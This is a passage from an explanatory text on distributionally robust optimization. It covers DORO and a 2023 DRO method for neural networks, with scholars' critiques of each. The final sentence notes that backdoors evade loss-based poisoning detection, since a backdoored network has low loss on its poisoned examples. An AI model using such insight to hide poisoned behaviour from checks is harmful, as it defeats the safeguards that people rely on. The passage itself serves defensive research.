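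The proof requires a linear model and a convex loss, so it doesn't cover deep networks. Methods that could apply to deep networks have weaker guarantees. In 2021 Runtian Zhai and colleagues proposed DORO, which discards the part of the training data that contributes most to the worst-case loss and then guards against reweighting of the rest. On the ten points, DORO would return 0. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has shown how close DORO's algorithm comes to the best solution, or how long it would take to get there.

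In 2023 Amine Bennouna, Ryan Lucas and Bart Van Parys developed a DRO method for neural networks. The set of distributions it guards against allows for sampling error and for data in which a few points move anywhere and the rest move slightly. Nietert and colleagues call the method efficient and statistically reliable, but note that its developers had not analysed whether it is the best possible or whether it withstands Huber's contamination.

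Backdoors would be difficult for any method that identifies poisoned examples by their large loss, because a network that has learned a backdoor has a low loss on those examples.
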